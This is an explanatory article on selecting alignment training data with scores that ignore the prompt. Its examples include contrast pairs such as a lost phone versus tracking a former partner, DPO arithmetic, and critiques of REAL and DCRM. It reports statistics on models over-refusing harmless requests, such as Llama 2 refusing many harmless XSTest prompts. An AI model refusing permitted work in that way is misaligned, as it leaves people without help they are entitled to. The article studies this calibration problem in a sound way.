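# Selecting alignment training data without looking at the prompt

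## What data selection is and what a selection score can see

Data selection means choosing which examples from a larger pool a machine-learning model will train on. Developers of language models do it at every stage of training. They first train a model on a very large body of text (pretraining), which teaches it to continue text, and then on examples of how an assistant should behave. In this later stage, alignment training, the model learns to follow instructions, answer helpfully and refuse harmful requests. Each example has a prompt, which is everything the model receives before it replies, and at least one response.

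Most selection methods give every example a score and keep the examples that score well. Some compute the score from the response alone. That can matter for safety, because the same response can be right after one prompt and harmful after another.

A safety distinction is context-dependent when the same response is acceptable after one prompt and harmful after another. For example, suppose someone has lost their phone and asks how to find it. A good response tells them to sign in to the phone maker's tracking service, select the device and read its location off a map. The same directions would help a stalker if the person asking had instead written that a former partner had cut off contact, that they still knew the partner's password, and that they wanted to know where the partner's phone was. A training set can teach this distinction with a contrast pair, which is two examples with similar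 prompts that call for opposite treatment. In this case, the pair would include directions as the response to the first prompt and a refusal as the response to the second.

Similar cases appear in developers' guidance and in benchmarks. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of how its model Claude should behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should tell a user how to whittle a knife but should withhold the information if the user wants the knife to kill their sister. The grading instructions in OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) sort user intent into benign, unclear and malicious. One example of unclear intent is a request for code to get back into one's own account, when the same code would also work on other people's accounts. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a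 malicious version of one task. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs a single query, such as how to check someone's academic achievements, with both a harmless and a malicious scenario. The query is worded the same in both, so no score computed from only the query and its answer could tell them apart. The phone example is easier because the prompt includes the purpose, so any score that uses the prompt can take the purpose into account.

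### Training on examples and on preferences

In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains to reproduce example responses to prompts. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, the loss is $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to that response after that prompt. Training lowers the loss, which raises the probability. Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, describe selection as reweighting the examples in this objective, with rejected examples given weight zero. If selection keeps the lost-phone directions and drops the refusal to the stalker, this part of the data still trains the model to give directions but no longer teaches it when to refuse. The model may still refuse, having learned to from other examples.

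Developers also train on preference pairs, which consist of two responses to one prompt with a label for the better one. A common way to use them is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

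$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(x, y_w) - d(x, y_l)\,]\big)$$

averaged over all pairs, where $d(x, y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ measures how far training has raised the probability of a response. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before this training, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective holds the model to the reference. At the start the two models are identical, both values of $d$ are 0, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. It falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The updates put most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

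Every term in that formula includes the prompt $x$. In the lost-phone pair, the directions are $y_w$ and a refusal is $y_l$; in the former-partner pair, the same two texts could appear with the labels reversed. DPO can learn from both pairs without contradiction because each comparison is conditioned on its own prompt. A selection rule that ignores $x$ therefore leaves out information that DPO uses in training.

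### Why developers discard most of a pool

Much of the data in a pool is of little use. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026), a survey, lists the defects that developers try to remove: errors and other noise, near-identical copies, a narrow range of styles and topics, and examples too easy to teach much. It cites estimates that 3–14% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in some web-crawl datasets appear in near-identical form in several documents, though these estimates are for pretraining data.

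One reason to select data is that a small set can train a model as well as a large one, or better. In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) assembled a pool of 300,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and found that training on 3,000 well-chosen ones gave results comparable to training on the whole pool. When they selected more, performance rose for a while and then declined. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that models trained on a selected 10% of a dataset did better than models trained on all of it in nearly every evaluation. Selection can also reduce the work of labelling preference data. The method in *REAL* (2024) chooses which pairs of responses to send to human annotators, which is estimated to save up to 65% of their work.

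These results are good, and they explain why selection is routine. But Liu and colleagues' benchmarks cover conversation, reasoning, knowledge and truthfulness. None of them measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a subset that matches the full pool on those benchmarks could still have lost examples that matter for safety.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Many selection methods measure how similar two texts are, usually by comparing their embeddings. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

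The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 to 1, and is 1 when the embeddings point in exactly the same direction. Suppose three texts have the embeddings $a = (3, 4)$, $b = (4, 3)$ and $c = (4, -3)$, each of length 5. The similarity of $a$ and $b$ is $(12 + 12)/25 = 0.96$, and the similarity of $a$ and $c$ is $(12 - 12)/25 = 0$.

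Liu and colleagues use such a number to keep their selection varied. Their filter considers examples from best score to worst and adds one only if its similarity to the nearest example already in the set is below 0.9. They call this number a distance, but the rule produces variety only if it is a similarity. If $a$ were already in the set, the filter would reject $b$ and accept $c$.

The similarity between two examples depends on which text the developer embeds. If the developer embeds only the responses, the two copies of the phone directions have a similarity of 1, because they are the same text. If the developer embeds prompt and response together, the two lists of numbers will differ, though perhaps not by much when a two-line prompt precedes a page of directions. With invented values of $(10, 1)$ for the lost phone and $(10, 2)$ for the former partner's phone, the similarity is about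 0.995, so they would count as the same example at a threshold of 0.9.

### Sorting scores by their input

Zeng and colleagues sort selection methods by what they favour, such as high loss, high quality or diversity. Sorting them by what goes into the score is more useful for finding out whether a method can take context into account. A quality score, for instance, may be just the word count of the response, or it may come from a model given the whole conversation.

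| Input to the score | Typical example | Same directions after the two phone prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | Length or complexity of the instruction | Can differ, but a refusal would get the same score as the directions |
| Response alone | Length of the response; similarity of two responses | Always identical |
| Prompt and response joined | Embedding of the whole conversation; loss on the response given the prompt | Can differ, perhaps only slightly |
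| Both, plus a judgement of whether the response suits the prompt | Rating by a trained scorer | Can differ, if the judgement takes harm into account |

Liu and colleagues tested several of these kinds of score, each time selecting 6,000 examples, fine-tuning a model on them and grading it on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks that GPT-4 marks out of ten. On a lower-quality pool of 100,000 examples, random selection gave 4.93 and picking the longest instructions gave 4.00. Picking the longest responses gave 5.65, almost the same as the 5.67 from a purpose-built quality scorer. On their better pool, the scorer led response length by more, 6.19 to 5.94. A score that ignores the prompt can therefore take little compute and still do well on a general benchmark, which gives developers a reason to use one.

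The quality scorer does use the prompt. To build it, Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite responses to make them progressively better and then rank the versions. They trained a smaller model to predict the resulting scores from the prompt and response together. The rewriting aimed mainly at helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and detail, a list that does not include avoiding harm. Clear directions for finding a former partner's phone are relevant and detailed, so a scorer with those criteria might well rate them highly. Scoring how well a response fits its prompt preserves a safety distinction only if the criteria for fit include safety.

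In practice developers combine several scores. The full method of Liu and colleagues multiplies a complexity score, computed from the prompt, by the quality score and then applies the embedding filter. A pipeline like this can take context into account at one step and lose it at another, so each step is worth checking separately.

### What counts as prompt-agnostic

Write $s(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Selection is prompt-agnostic when

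$$s(x, y) = s(x', y)$$

for every response $y$ and every two prompts $x$ and $x'$. In words: replacing the prompt leaves the score unchanged. For preference data the same test applies with the pair of responses in place of $y$. The method in *REAL* passes it, since it chooses pairs by the similarity of their response embeddings "independently of prompts". Response length passes too.

The definition describes how the score works, and a method can meet it without doing damage. Random selection is prompt-agnostic, yet on average it preserves the mixture of the pool. Responses also often reveal something about their prompts. A refusal that begins "I can't help you track your former partner" gives away most of the request, so a score computed from that response alone may pick up some of the context. But a prompt-agnostic score cannot give different values to the same response after two different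 prompts. Whether that loses a safety distinction depends on what the rest of the pool contains.

A context-insensitive score, unlike a prompt-agnostic one, is given the prompt but changes little when the prompt changes. The joined embedding in the invented example above behaves this way. A developer can usually tell from the code whether a score is prompt-agnostic, but has to test for context-insensitivity by swapping prompts while holding responses fixed and measuring how far the scores move. Whether a change counts as small depends on the decision the score is used for. A shift of 0.005 in similarity doesn't matter if the threshold is 0.9 and both values are near 1, but it could change the outcome for an example right at the threshold.

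Prompt-only selection has the opposite limitation. Its score stays the same when the response changes, so $s(x, y) = s(x, y')$. It can identify the former-partner prompt as sensitive and keep such prompts in the training set. But it cannot distinguish a refusal from a set of directions, so it could keep a harmful demonstration as readily as a good one.

### Two measures of refusal

To find out whether selection has harmed a model's sense of context, one has to measure both the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless requests it refuses. The second is called over-refusal, and it often happens because harmless requests are worded like harmful ones. Suppose 100 people ask about their own lost phones and 100 ask about a former partner's. A model that refuses only the second group and a model that refuses only the first both have an overall refusal rate of 50%.

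*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.032) between their rates of over-refusal and harmful compliance. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that draw unsafe content, which is not simply what remains after refusals, because a model can also give a safe answer to a harmful request. On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and complied unsafely with 0.30% of harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% and complied with 29.71%. Airavata-7B did badly on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%.

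Refusing harmful requests and helping with permitted ones can also improve together or trade off from one model version to the next. Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 61 harmful and 61 permitted coding requests related to cybersecurity. The model refused 84.3% of the harmful ones, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones, up from 88.7%. On similar coding tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more.

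Even two separate rates can mislead if the harmless and harmful prompts are about different subjects. A model that answered every question about phones and refused every question about explosives might look well calibrated on both and still help the stalker. Uppaal and colleagues therefore also count how often a model responds safely to all three versions of the same task. This figure can't exceed average safety, because one unsafe response fails the whole set, but the size of the gap is informative. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B had comparable average safety, but GPT-5.4 was safe on more complete sets.

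## When ignoring the prompt loses a safety distinction

A filter that scores only the response applies the same rule after every prompt, but it can still change what a model learns to do after each prompt. A short calculation gives the size of the change.

Suppose a filter keeps each example with a probability $k(y)$ that depends on the response $y$ and not on the prompt $x$. Let $p(x, y)$ be the share of the pool that consists of prompt $x$ with response $y$. On average, the share in the selected set is

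$$q(x, y) = \frac{p(x, y)\,k(y)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the fraction of the whole pool that the filter keeps.

Because $k(y)$ does not depend on the prompt, it cancels, and $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$. Selection therefore does not change the mix of prompts for a given response. If two thirds of the refusals in the pool follow harmful requests, so do two thirds of the refusals that remain after selection.

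The mix of responses to a given prompt does change. Write $R$ for refusing and $C$ for complying, and suppose the filter keeps all refusals at one rate and all compliant answers at another. Then

$$\frac{q(R \mid x)}{q(C \mid x)} = \frac{k(R)}{k(C)} \cdot \frac{p(R \mid x)}{p(C \mid x)}$$

The filter multiplies the odds of refusing by the same factor, $k(R)/k(C)$, whether someone has lost a phone or wants to stalk a former partner. With random selection the factor is 1, so the odds stay the same on average.

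Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model the mix of responses to each prompt, so this second result is what matters for behaviour. Zeng and colleagues show that a model flexible enough to fit the selected data exactly would reproduce $q(y \mid x)$ rather than the proportions in the original pool.

### A filter that drops refusals

Refusals are often short, so a filter that favours long responses tends to remove them. Such a filter is a realistic choice, since selecting by response length worked almost as well as using a purpose-built quality scorer in one of the tests by Liu and colleagues.

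In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 examples, 10% of the prompts are harmful. Refusals make up 90% of the responses to harmful prompts and 5% of the responses to harmless ones. The filter keeps 20% of the refusals and all other responses.

| Example | In the pool | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, refusal | 900 | 180 |
| Harmful prompt, compliant answer | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless prompt, refusal | 450 | 90 |
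| Harmless prompt, compliant answer | 8,550 | 8,550 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,920 |

Of the 280 harmful prompts that remain, 180 (about 64%) come with a refusal, down from 90%. Harmful prompts fall from 10% of the data to about 3%. Over-refusal falls from 5% of harmless prompts to about 1%.

The odds of refusal for harmful prompts are 171 times the odds for harmless ones, both before and after the filter. By that measure, the filtered data separate the two kinds of prompt as well as the original data did. But the filter has made compliance more common for both kinds, and in more than a third of the examples with harmful prompts, the response now complies.

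A filter that instead keeps every refusal and only a fifth of the other responses raises refusal of harmful prompts to about 98%, but it also raises over-refusal to about 21%. No choice of $k(R)$ and $k(C)$ improves both rates, because both always move in the same direction. Improving both would require removing the 100 harmful answers and the 450 needless refusals, and a developer can't identify these without the prompts.

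Adding a filter that scores only the prompt doesn't solve this. Keeping all the remaining harmful prompts and a quarter of the harmless ones would bring harmful prompts back to about 11% of the data, but still only 64% of those prompts would have refusals as responses.

A model trained on the filtered set would not necessarily comply with 36% of harmful requests, because even a small number of refusals can make a model much safer. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned models on 20,000 general-purpose instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals. Adding about 3% made the models substantially safer, but adding too many made them refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The 180 refusals of harmful prompts that remain in the table are about 2% of the filtered set, which might still be enough to teach refusal,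 but the set also contains 100 examples that teach the model to comply with such prompts.

### Identical responses after different prompts

The table treats refusals and answers as two broad types. The problem is plainer when the responses are word-for-word the same.

Suppose that 100 examples in a pool contain the same directions for locating a phone. In 95 of them the prompt is harmless, and in 5 the person asking wants to follow someone. A response-only score is equal for all 100, so a filter with a cut-off either keeps the 5 harmful examples or loses the 95 good ones. A filter that kept each copy with probability one half would leave about 47 or 48 harmless examples and 2 or 3 harmful ones, which is still 5%. (Deduplication behaves differently, because whether it keeps one copy depends on which other copies it has kept.)

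Neither option always does serious harm. Losing 95 copies of the same directions does little harm if the pool has other examples about lost phones, and a developer might reasonably prefer that loss to training on 5 answers that help a stalker. The loss does more harm when the response is common. If a developer discards every copy of a stock refusal because some are over-refusals, the training set also loses the copies given in response to dangerous requests.

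### When the response is enough

Withholding the prompt costs nothing when the response alone settles whether an example belongs in the training set.

Ignoring the prompt does not lose the safety distinction when the harm is visible in the response. One test instruction used by Bianchi and colleagues is to explain why putting a potato in a car's exhaust pipe reduces pollution. A response that goes along with this is bad advice after almost any prompt, so a scorer could reject it without seeing the prompt.

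A response may also restate the request, as some refusals do, and as an answer does if it begins by repeating the user's purpose.

Finally, if each response in the pool occurs with a single prompt, and each prompt with a single response, then the response identifies the prompt. In principle, a response-only rule could then keep any set of examples a developer wanted. In practice, most scores would give nearly the same value to two sets of phone directions that differ only in their greeting, so a rule based on such a score would probably keep both or drop both.

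These conditions guarantee that the response contains the necessary information, but not that the score uses it. Even if every prompt and response in the table above were unique, a filter on length would still cut refusal of harmful prompts to 64%.

### Checking the conditions against safety data

Scoring responses without their prompts is least reliable for refusals. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, in ten types such as words with two meanings, figures of speech and questions about video games. It also contains 200 harmful counterparts made by small edits, so that a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program) has a counterpart about killing a person. Instructions for stopping a program are recognisably harmless without the prompt, but a refusal may not reveal which of the two questions it follows.

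Whether a refusal's wording shows that it was needless depends on the model that wrote it. Röttger and colleagues found that nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals of the harmless prompts were the sentence "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", whereas other models' refusals were often long and varied. A response-only filter therefore couldn't pick out the needless refusals in training data written by GPT-4, but it might if a wordier model had written the data. Some newer systems also seem to standardise their refusals. *RefusalBench*, a May 2026 evaluation of 19 models on prompts about biological research, reports that 99.8% of strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code. It interprets this as a sign of a small set of templates, although a shared code doesn't prove that the wording was the same.

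XSTest also shows that models can refuse harmless prompts when they respond to the words rather than the request. Llama 2 with its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14%. An early Mistral model had the reverse problem, refusing almost none of the harmless prompts but fully refusing only 23.5% of the harmful ones. GPT-4 did best overall, refusing 6.4% of the harmless prompts and 97.5% of the harmful ones.

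Röttger and colleagues suspect that words such as "killing" appeared mostly in harmful contexts in Llama 2's safety training data, so the model learned to refuse prompts containing them. They could not check, because Meta had not published the data. If they are right, a response-only filter could make the problem worse, even where harm is usually visible in the response. For example, a filter that removed every response containing violent words would also remove instructions for killing a Python process, which teach the model a harmless meaning of "killing".

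Some safety datasets take the prompt into account when labelling responses. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, with more than three annotations each on average. Annotators judged each pair as a whole against 14 categories of harm, and marked it safe only if it carried no risk in any of them. Ji and colleagues chose this approach because moderation systems that score each message separately reject many questions that could have been answered safely. They also had annotators rank helpfulness separately from harmlessness, because a response can be helpful in the narrow sense and still be extremely harmful, as with detailed instructions for making methamphetamine.

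*BeaverTails* has about six answers per question, so a filter can change the mix of answers to a given question. But the answers in the first release average 61 words, which is probably enough for most of them to reveal what the question was about. The dataset therefore supports labelling each question and answer as a pair, but does not show how many labels would have been wrong if annotators had read only the answer.

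An older dataset, from *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021), comes closer to measuring this. Annotators first read chatbot-style responses without the preceding message and kept those that seemed safe. They then labelled those responses again with the message shown. This produced 5,181 responses that are acceptable alone but unsafe in context, such as "I think so" in reply to a racist generalisation, and 6,311 safe ones.

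Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise the unsafe responses and the type of harm. The classifiers reached an F1 score of 84.0 out of 100 when they saw the preceding message and 70.6 when they did not. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases the classifier finds.) The gap varied widely by type of harm. For unqualified medical advice, the score fell only from 94.5 to 90.9, since the response mentions medicines and treatments. For replies that insult the user, it fell from 85.2 to 63.0. Responses therefore carry a good deal of information about their context, but the amount depends on the kind of harm, so a filter that ignores the prompt may fail for insults even if it works for medical advice.

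### How often context changes the verdict

Cases where context reverses a judgement are uncommon in ordinary data. The best estimates come from comments that people wrote online, which may differ from an assistant's responses. *Toxicity Detection* (2020) compared judgements of 250 randomly chosen Wikipedia comments with and without the surrounding conversation, and found that context changed the perceived toxicity of 13 (5.2%). *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) reports a change for 12% of tweets, mostly from toxic to non-toxic. On closer inspection, context was not important in 31% of those cases, so it mattered for about 8% of the tweets.

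Cases where a response's safety depends on the prompt can be too rare to visibly change an average score. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) reports that giving a toxicity detector the context has no visible effect on its scores on an ordinary sample of posts, because the toxicity of most posts doesn't depend on context. Similarly, a developer who compared a response-only filter with a context-aware one on a general safety test might see no difference, even if the response-only filter had lost most of the contrast pairs.

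Recent benchmarks focus on cases where context matters. They can't show how common these cases are in training data, but they show that such cases arise across many subjects. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 450 harmful-looking queries with one safe and one unsafe context. It used about 21 annotators per case, enough to test statistically whether context changes people's judgements of the same query, and found a highly significant effect (p < 0.0001). Seven language models acting as judges agreed with the majority of annotators in 78% to 89% of cases, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page.

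Other benchmarks vary the user. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,507 instructions that are ordinary for most people but risky for someone with a particular medical condition or criminal record. Advice on lighting a fire quickly, for example, suits a camper but not someone with a record of arson. The 18 models tested refused only 18.6% of these instructions on average, although each prompt included the user's profile. One example treats helping a person with depression to buy cocktail ingredients as unsafe, and many people would disagree that an assistant should refuse. But the low average suggests that a model used to write training responses will often give both kinds of user the same answer, and response-only selection fails when that happens.

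Context can also change an answer's safety by degrees. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate health and financial advice on a seven-point scale. The same advice scored about 5 ("safe") when the model had no information about the user, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it was given the profile of a highly vulnerable user. The ratings were not validated against human ratings, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. The gap did not close even when the prompts included the details users said they would disclose. In such cases, even a score that uses the whole prompt lacks some of the relevant context.

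A scorer also has to respond to the context it receives. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 pairs of situations in which an AI agent is about to take the same action, with one fact changed so that the action is safe in one and unsafe in the other. Two annotators checked 120 of the pairs, and both approved 87.5% of them on every criterion. Six models, acting as judges, blocked the action 53 to 73 percentage points more often in the unsafe version. The difference was largest for explicit rules, at 84 to 95 points, but only 31 to 47 points when the changed fact concerned consent or the permitted scope of the action, such as its purpose or audience. The two phone requests differ in purpose and consent, where these judges were least reliable. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and likewise found that they seldom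 changed a verdict when the context or the stated definition of safety contradicted what they had learned in training.

The effect of one piece of context can depend on another. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) combines two images of lifting equipment with two requests. With an image showing damage, one of the risk labels is 1 when the request is to lift a load and 0 when it is to give a lesson with no load. With the other image, the label is 0 for both requests. A scorer that added separate ratings for the image and the request could not reproduce this pattern. Similarly, a scorer that adds a prompt rating to a response rating would always rank directions and a refusal in the same order, even though directions are better after one phone prompt and a refusal is better after the other.

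Context can change a model's response without marking a safety distinction that selection should preserve. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) sent identical, ambiguous cybersecurity requests to eight models. The models complied with 75.3% of requests sent on their own, 57.8% of those that followed a conversation in which an earlier request was refused, and 81.0% of those that followed one in which the earlier request was accepted. In a related test, compliance fell from 74.2% to 57.2% after a neutral conversation about breaking a task into steps. A neutral conversation gives no obvious reason to refuse, so a training set that preserved this difference would teach a model to be inconsistent. Developers therefore need to keep a record of the prompts and judge which differences between responses the prompts justify.

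## Choosing preference pairs by how different the responses are

*REAL* estimates that labelling preference pairs costs between $0.10 and $1 per prompt, or $10,000 to $100,000 for 100,000 prompts. To reduce this cost, it proposes labelling only the pairs whose two responses differ most, whatever the prompt.

### How REAL measures the difference

The developer feeds each response, without its prompt, into the model they are about to train and records the activations of the last hidden layer. These activations are lists of numbers, one list per token, from which the model computes its predictions. The developer averages the lists to get the response's embedding. The cosine similarity of two embeddings measures how alike the responses are. This requires no preference labels, so the developer can do it before paying annotators.

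*REAL* calls a pair hard if its responses are similar and easy if they are dissimilar, because annotators have more trouble ranking similar responses. (The inequalities in its formulas are reversed, but the text makes the meaning clear.) For prompts with three or more responses, it also tests centroid pairs. It sorts the responses into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm, and picks the response nearest the centre of each.

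The embeddings $a = (3, 4)$, $b = (4, 3)$ and $c = (4, -3)$ used earlier could represent three responses to someone asking how to find a phone. Response $a$ gives directions, $b$ gives the same directions with a warning about tracking other people, and $c$ is a refusal. The similarity is 0.96 for $a$ and $b$, 0.28 for $b$ and $c$, and 0 for $a$ and $c$, so the hard pair is $a$ and $b$, and the easy pair is $a$ and $c$. K-means puts $a$ and $b$ in one cluster and $c$ in the other, so the centroid pair is $c$ with either $a$ or $b$. An annotator has to judge whether the warning is an improvement when comparing the hard pair, but only has to choose between helping and refusing when comparing the easy pair.

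*REAL* leaves out the prompt because DPO changes the probability of a response given its prompt, so an embedding of the two together moves during training. The probability of the response on its own should change little, because pretraining has largely settled it. Across six versions of a model saved 1,000 training steps apart, the response-only embeddings barely moved, and the similarities of 20 pairs stayed steady. Across models, embeddings from before and after training had a correlation of 0.7 to 0.85, which is high, but some pairs could still change places in the ranking.

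This supports measuring similarity once, before training, but it does not show that including the prompt wouldn't help. A developer could also embed each response together with its prompt just once, before training. Response length doesn't change during training either, but that doesn't make it a good guide to which pairs to label.

### Choosing within a prompt and across prompts

*REAL* tests its method on two kinds of data, and ignoring the prompt has different consequences in each.

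SHP2 contains posts from Reddit and similar sites, each with several replies, and its preference labels come from users' votes. *REAL* uses Reddit posts, most of which have three replies, and picks one pair of replies for each post. Because the method keeps every prompt in the training set and compares only responses to the same prompt, it can't remove a whole type of request. It can still miss a distinction, since an annotator given the easy pair in the phone example never compares the directions with and without the warning.

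HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, has separate collections for helpfulness and harmlessness, with two responses per prompt. Because each prompt has only one pair, *REAL* ranks all the pairs in a collection by similarity, keeps half, and discards the rest along with their prompts. The discarded prompts probably include requests that received two refusals, and requests that received two harmful answers, one slightly less bad than the other. Losing two near-identical refusals may do little harm, but a developer would have to read the discarded prompts to know whether the collection had lost a whole subject.

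Ranking across prompts can also preserve a context-dependent distinction. The lost-phone pair and the former-partner pair can contain the same two texts, directions and a refusal, with opposite labels because annotators see the prompt. Similarity doesn't depend on which response is preferred, so both pairs get the same score. Directions and a refusal are very different texts, so *REAL* would probably keep both pairs even though it ignores the prompt. A random half of the data would include both only about a quarter of the time.

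### What the results support

For the HH-RLHF experiments, *REAL* used Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters), Pythia (2.8 billion) and Llama 2 (7 billion). It first trained each model with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses from the whole training set, then with DPO on a random, hard or easy half. GPT-4 compared the resulting model's answers to 100 test prompts with answers from the same model before DPO. The table gives the share of comparisons that the DPO-trained model won.

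| Data and model | Random half | Hard half | Easy half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Phi-1.5 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Harmlessness, Pythia | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Harmlessness, Llama 2 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Helpfulness, Phi-1.5 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Helpfulness, Pythia | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Helpfulness, Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

*REAL* reports a 90% margin of error of 0.0074 for these figures, which would make most of the differences look solid, but the decimal point seems to be misplaced. A 90% margin is about 1.645 times the standard error, which the paper gives as 0.042 to 0.045, so the margin should be about 0.069 to 0.074.

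With the corrected margin, no single row shows a clear advantage for easy pairs over random ones. For Llama 2 on harmlessness, the win rates of 0.72 and 0.67 differ by five prompts out of 100. If they are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.065, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance. Using the same test prompts for both models might make the comparison more precise, but calculating by how much would require each prompt's result.

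The pattern across rows is more persuasive because easy pairs beat random pairs in all six, by 0.035 on average. The standard error of that average is about 0.026 if the rows are independent, but they aren't entirely, because the models trained on the same two collections. An advantage for easy pairs is therefore plausible but not established. Hard pairs beat random pairs in three rows and lost in three, so the win rates don't support *REAL*'s further conclusion that similar pairs hurt training.

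The results on about 1,500 labelled test pairs in each collection are better evidence. Models trained on easy pairs had a lower DPO loss and a wider margin between preferred and rejected responses than models trained on random pairs, while models trained on hard pairs did worse than those trained on random pairs. But these results are averages over all the test pairs, so a model trained on easy pairs could improve on them while getting worse at telling apart two similar responses, the kind of pair its training data left out.

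The estimated labelling savings of 28% to 65% come from the same margins. Models trained on easy pairs needed that much less data to match models trained on random pairs. But the fine-tuning before DPO used the preferred responses from the whole training set, and identifying those requires labelling every pair, so copying the experiment exactly would save no labelling. *REAL* points out that the fine-tuning could use other data, which would save labelling but might change the results.

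This design also limits what the experiment can show about safety. Every model had already trained on the preferred responses from the half it later dropped, including any refusals. And GPT-4 was told to pick the better answer, considering both accuracy and harmlessness, so a higher win rate on the harmlessness prompts could come from refusing more harmful requests or from refusing fewer harmless ones.

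On SHP2, *REAL* trained only Phi-1.5. The model trained on centroid pairs had the highest win rate, and the one trained on easy pairs lost least often. Hard pairs gave the worst test loss and margin. Every version of the training set had the same prompts, so the choice of prompts cannot explain the result. This makes SHP2 a fairer test of the method, although it contains Reddit advice on subjects such as music theory and doesn't measure safety.

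### What similar pairs contain

*REAL* attributes the weakness of hard pairs to label noise, or wrongly recorded preferences. To check this, it had GPT-4 relabel random samples of 200 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels least often on hard pairs and most often on easy ones.

Disagreement doesn't always mean a label was wrong. Sometimes two responses are equally good and no label would be right, so dropping the pair loses little. In other cases one response is clearly better, but the difference is easy to miss. Suppose someone asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day, and two 100-word answers are identical except that one gives the limit as 4 grams and the other as 8. The second answer could seriously injure the user. Yet the embedding is an average over all the tokens, so changing one number moves it very little, even though the activations of later tokens also change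 somewhat. *REAL* would rank this pair among the hardest and leave it out, although a developer should want to pay for its label.

The score fails here because it measures how much the two responses differ, not how much the difference matters. Leaving out the prompt doesn't cause this error, since the danger is visible in the response.

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a score that takes both into account:

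$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

Here $r$ is how much higher a reward model (a model trained to rate responses) rates the preferred response than the rejected one, $e$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and $p$ is the difference between the log-probabilities the language model assigns to the two responses given the prompt. The score is high when a small change in the text makes a large difference in quality.

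As an invented example, suppose that the reward model rates the safe paracetamol answer 1 point higher, and that $e = 1$ and $p = 2$. The score is then $0.231/4$, about 0.058. A pair with the same difference in rating but completely different wording, with $e = 400$ and $p = 50$, scores about 0.0005. DCRM would therefore favour the first pair, which *REAL* would discard, provided that the reward model rates the dangerous answer lower. Some reward models' ratings depend little on the prompt, so such a model might still fail to penalise an answer whose danger depends on who is asking.

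Huang and Goyal trained models on datasets with different average scores and measured the improvement on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions. The correlation with improvement was 0.59 for DCRM and −0.51 for edit distance alone, so datasets whose paired responses differed more in wording tended to give smaller gains. *REAL* measures difference in another way, which may explain why its findings seem to contradict this one. Edit distance counts every change of wording, and some of the datasets paired responses from two different models, which adds differences in style unrelated to quality.

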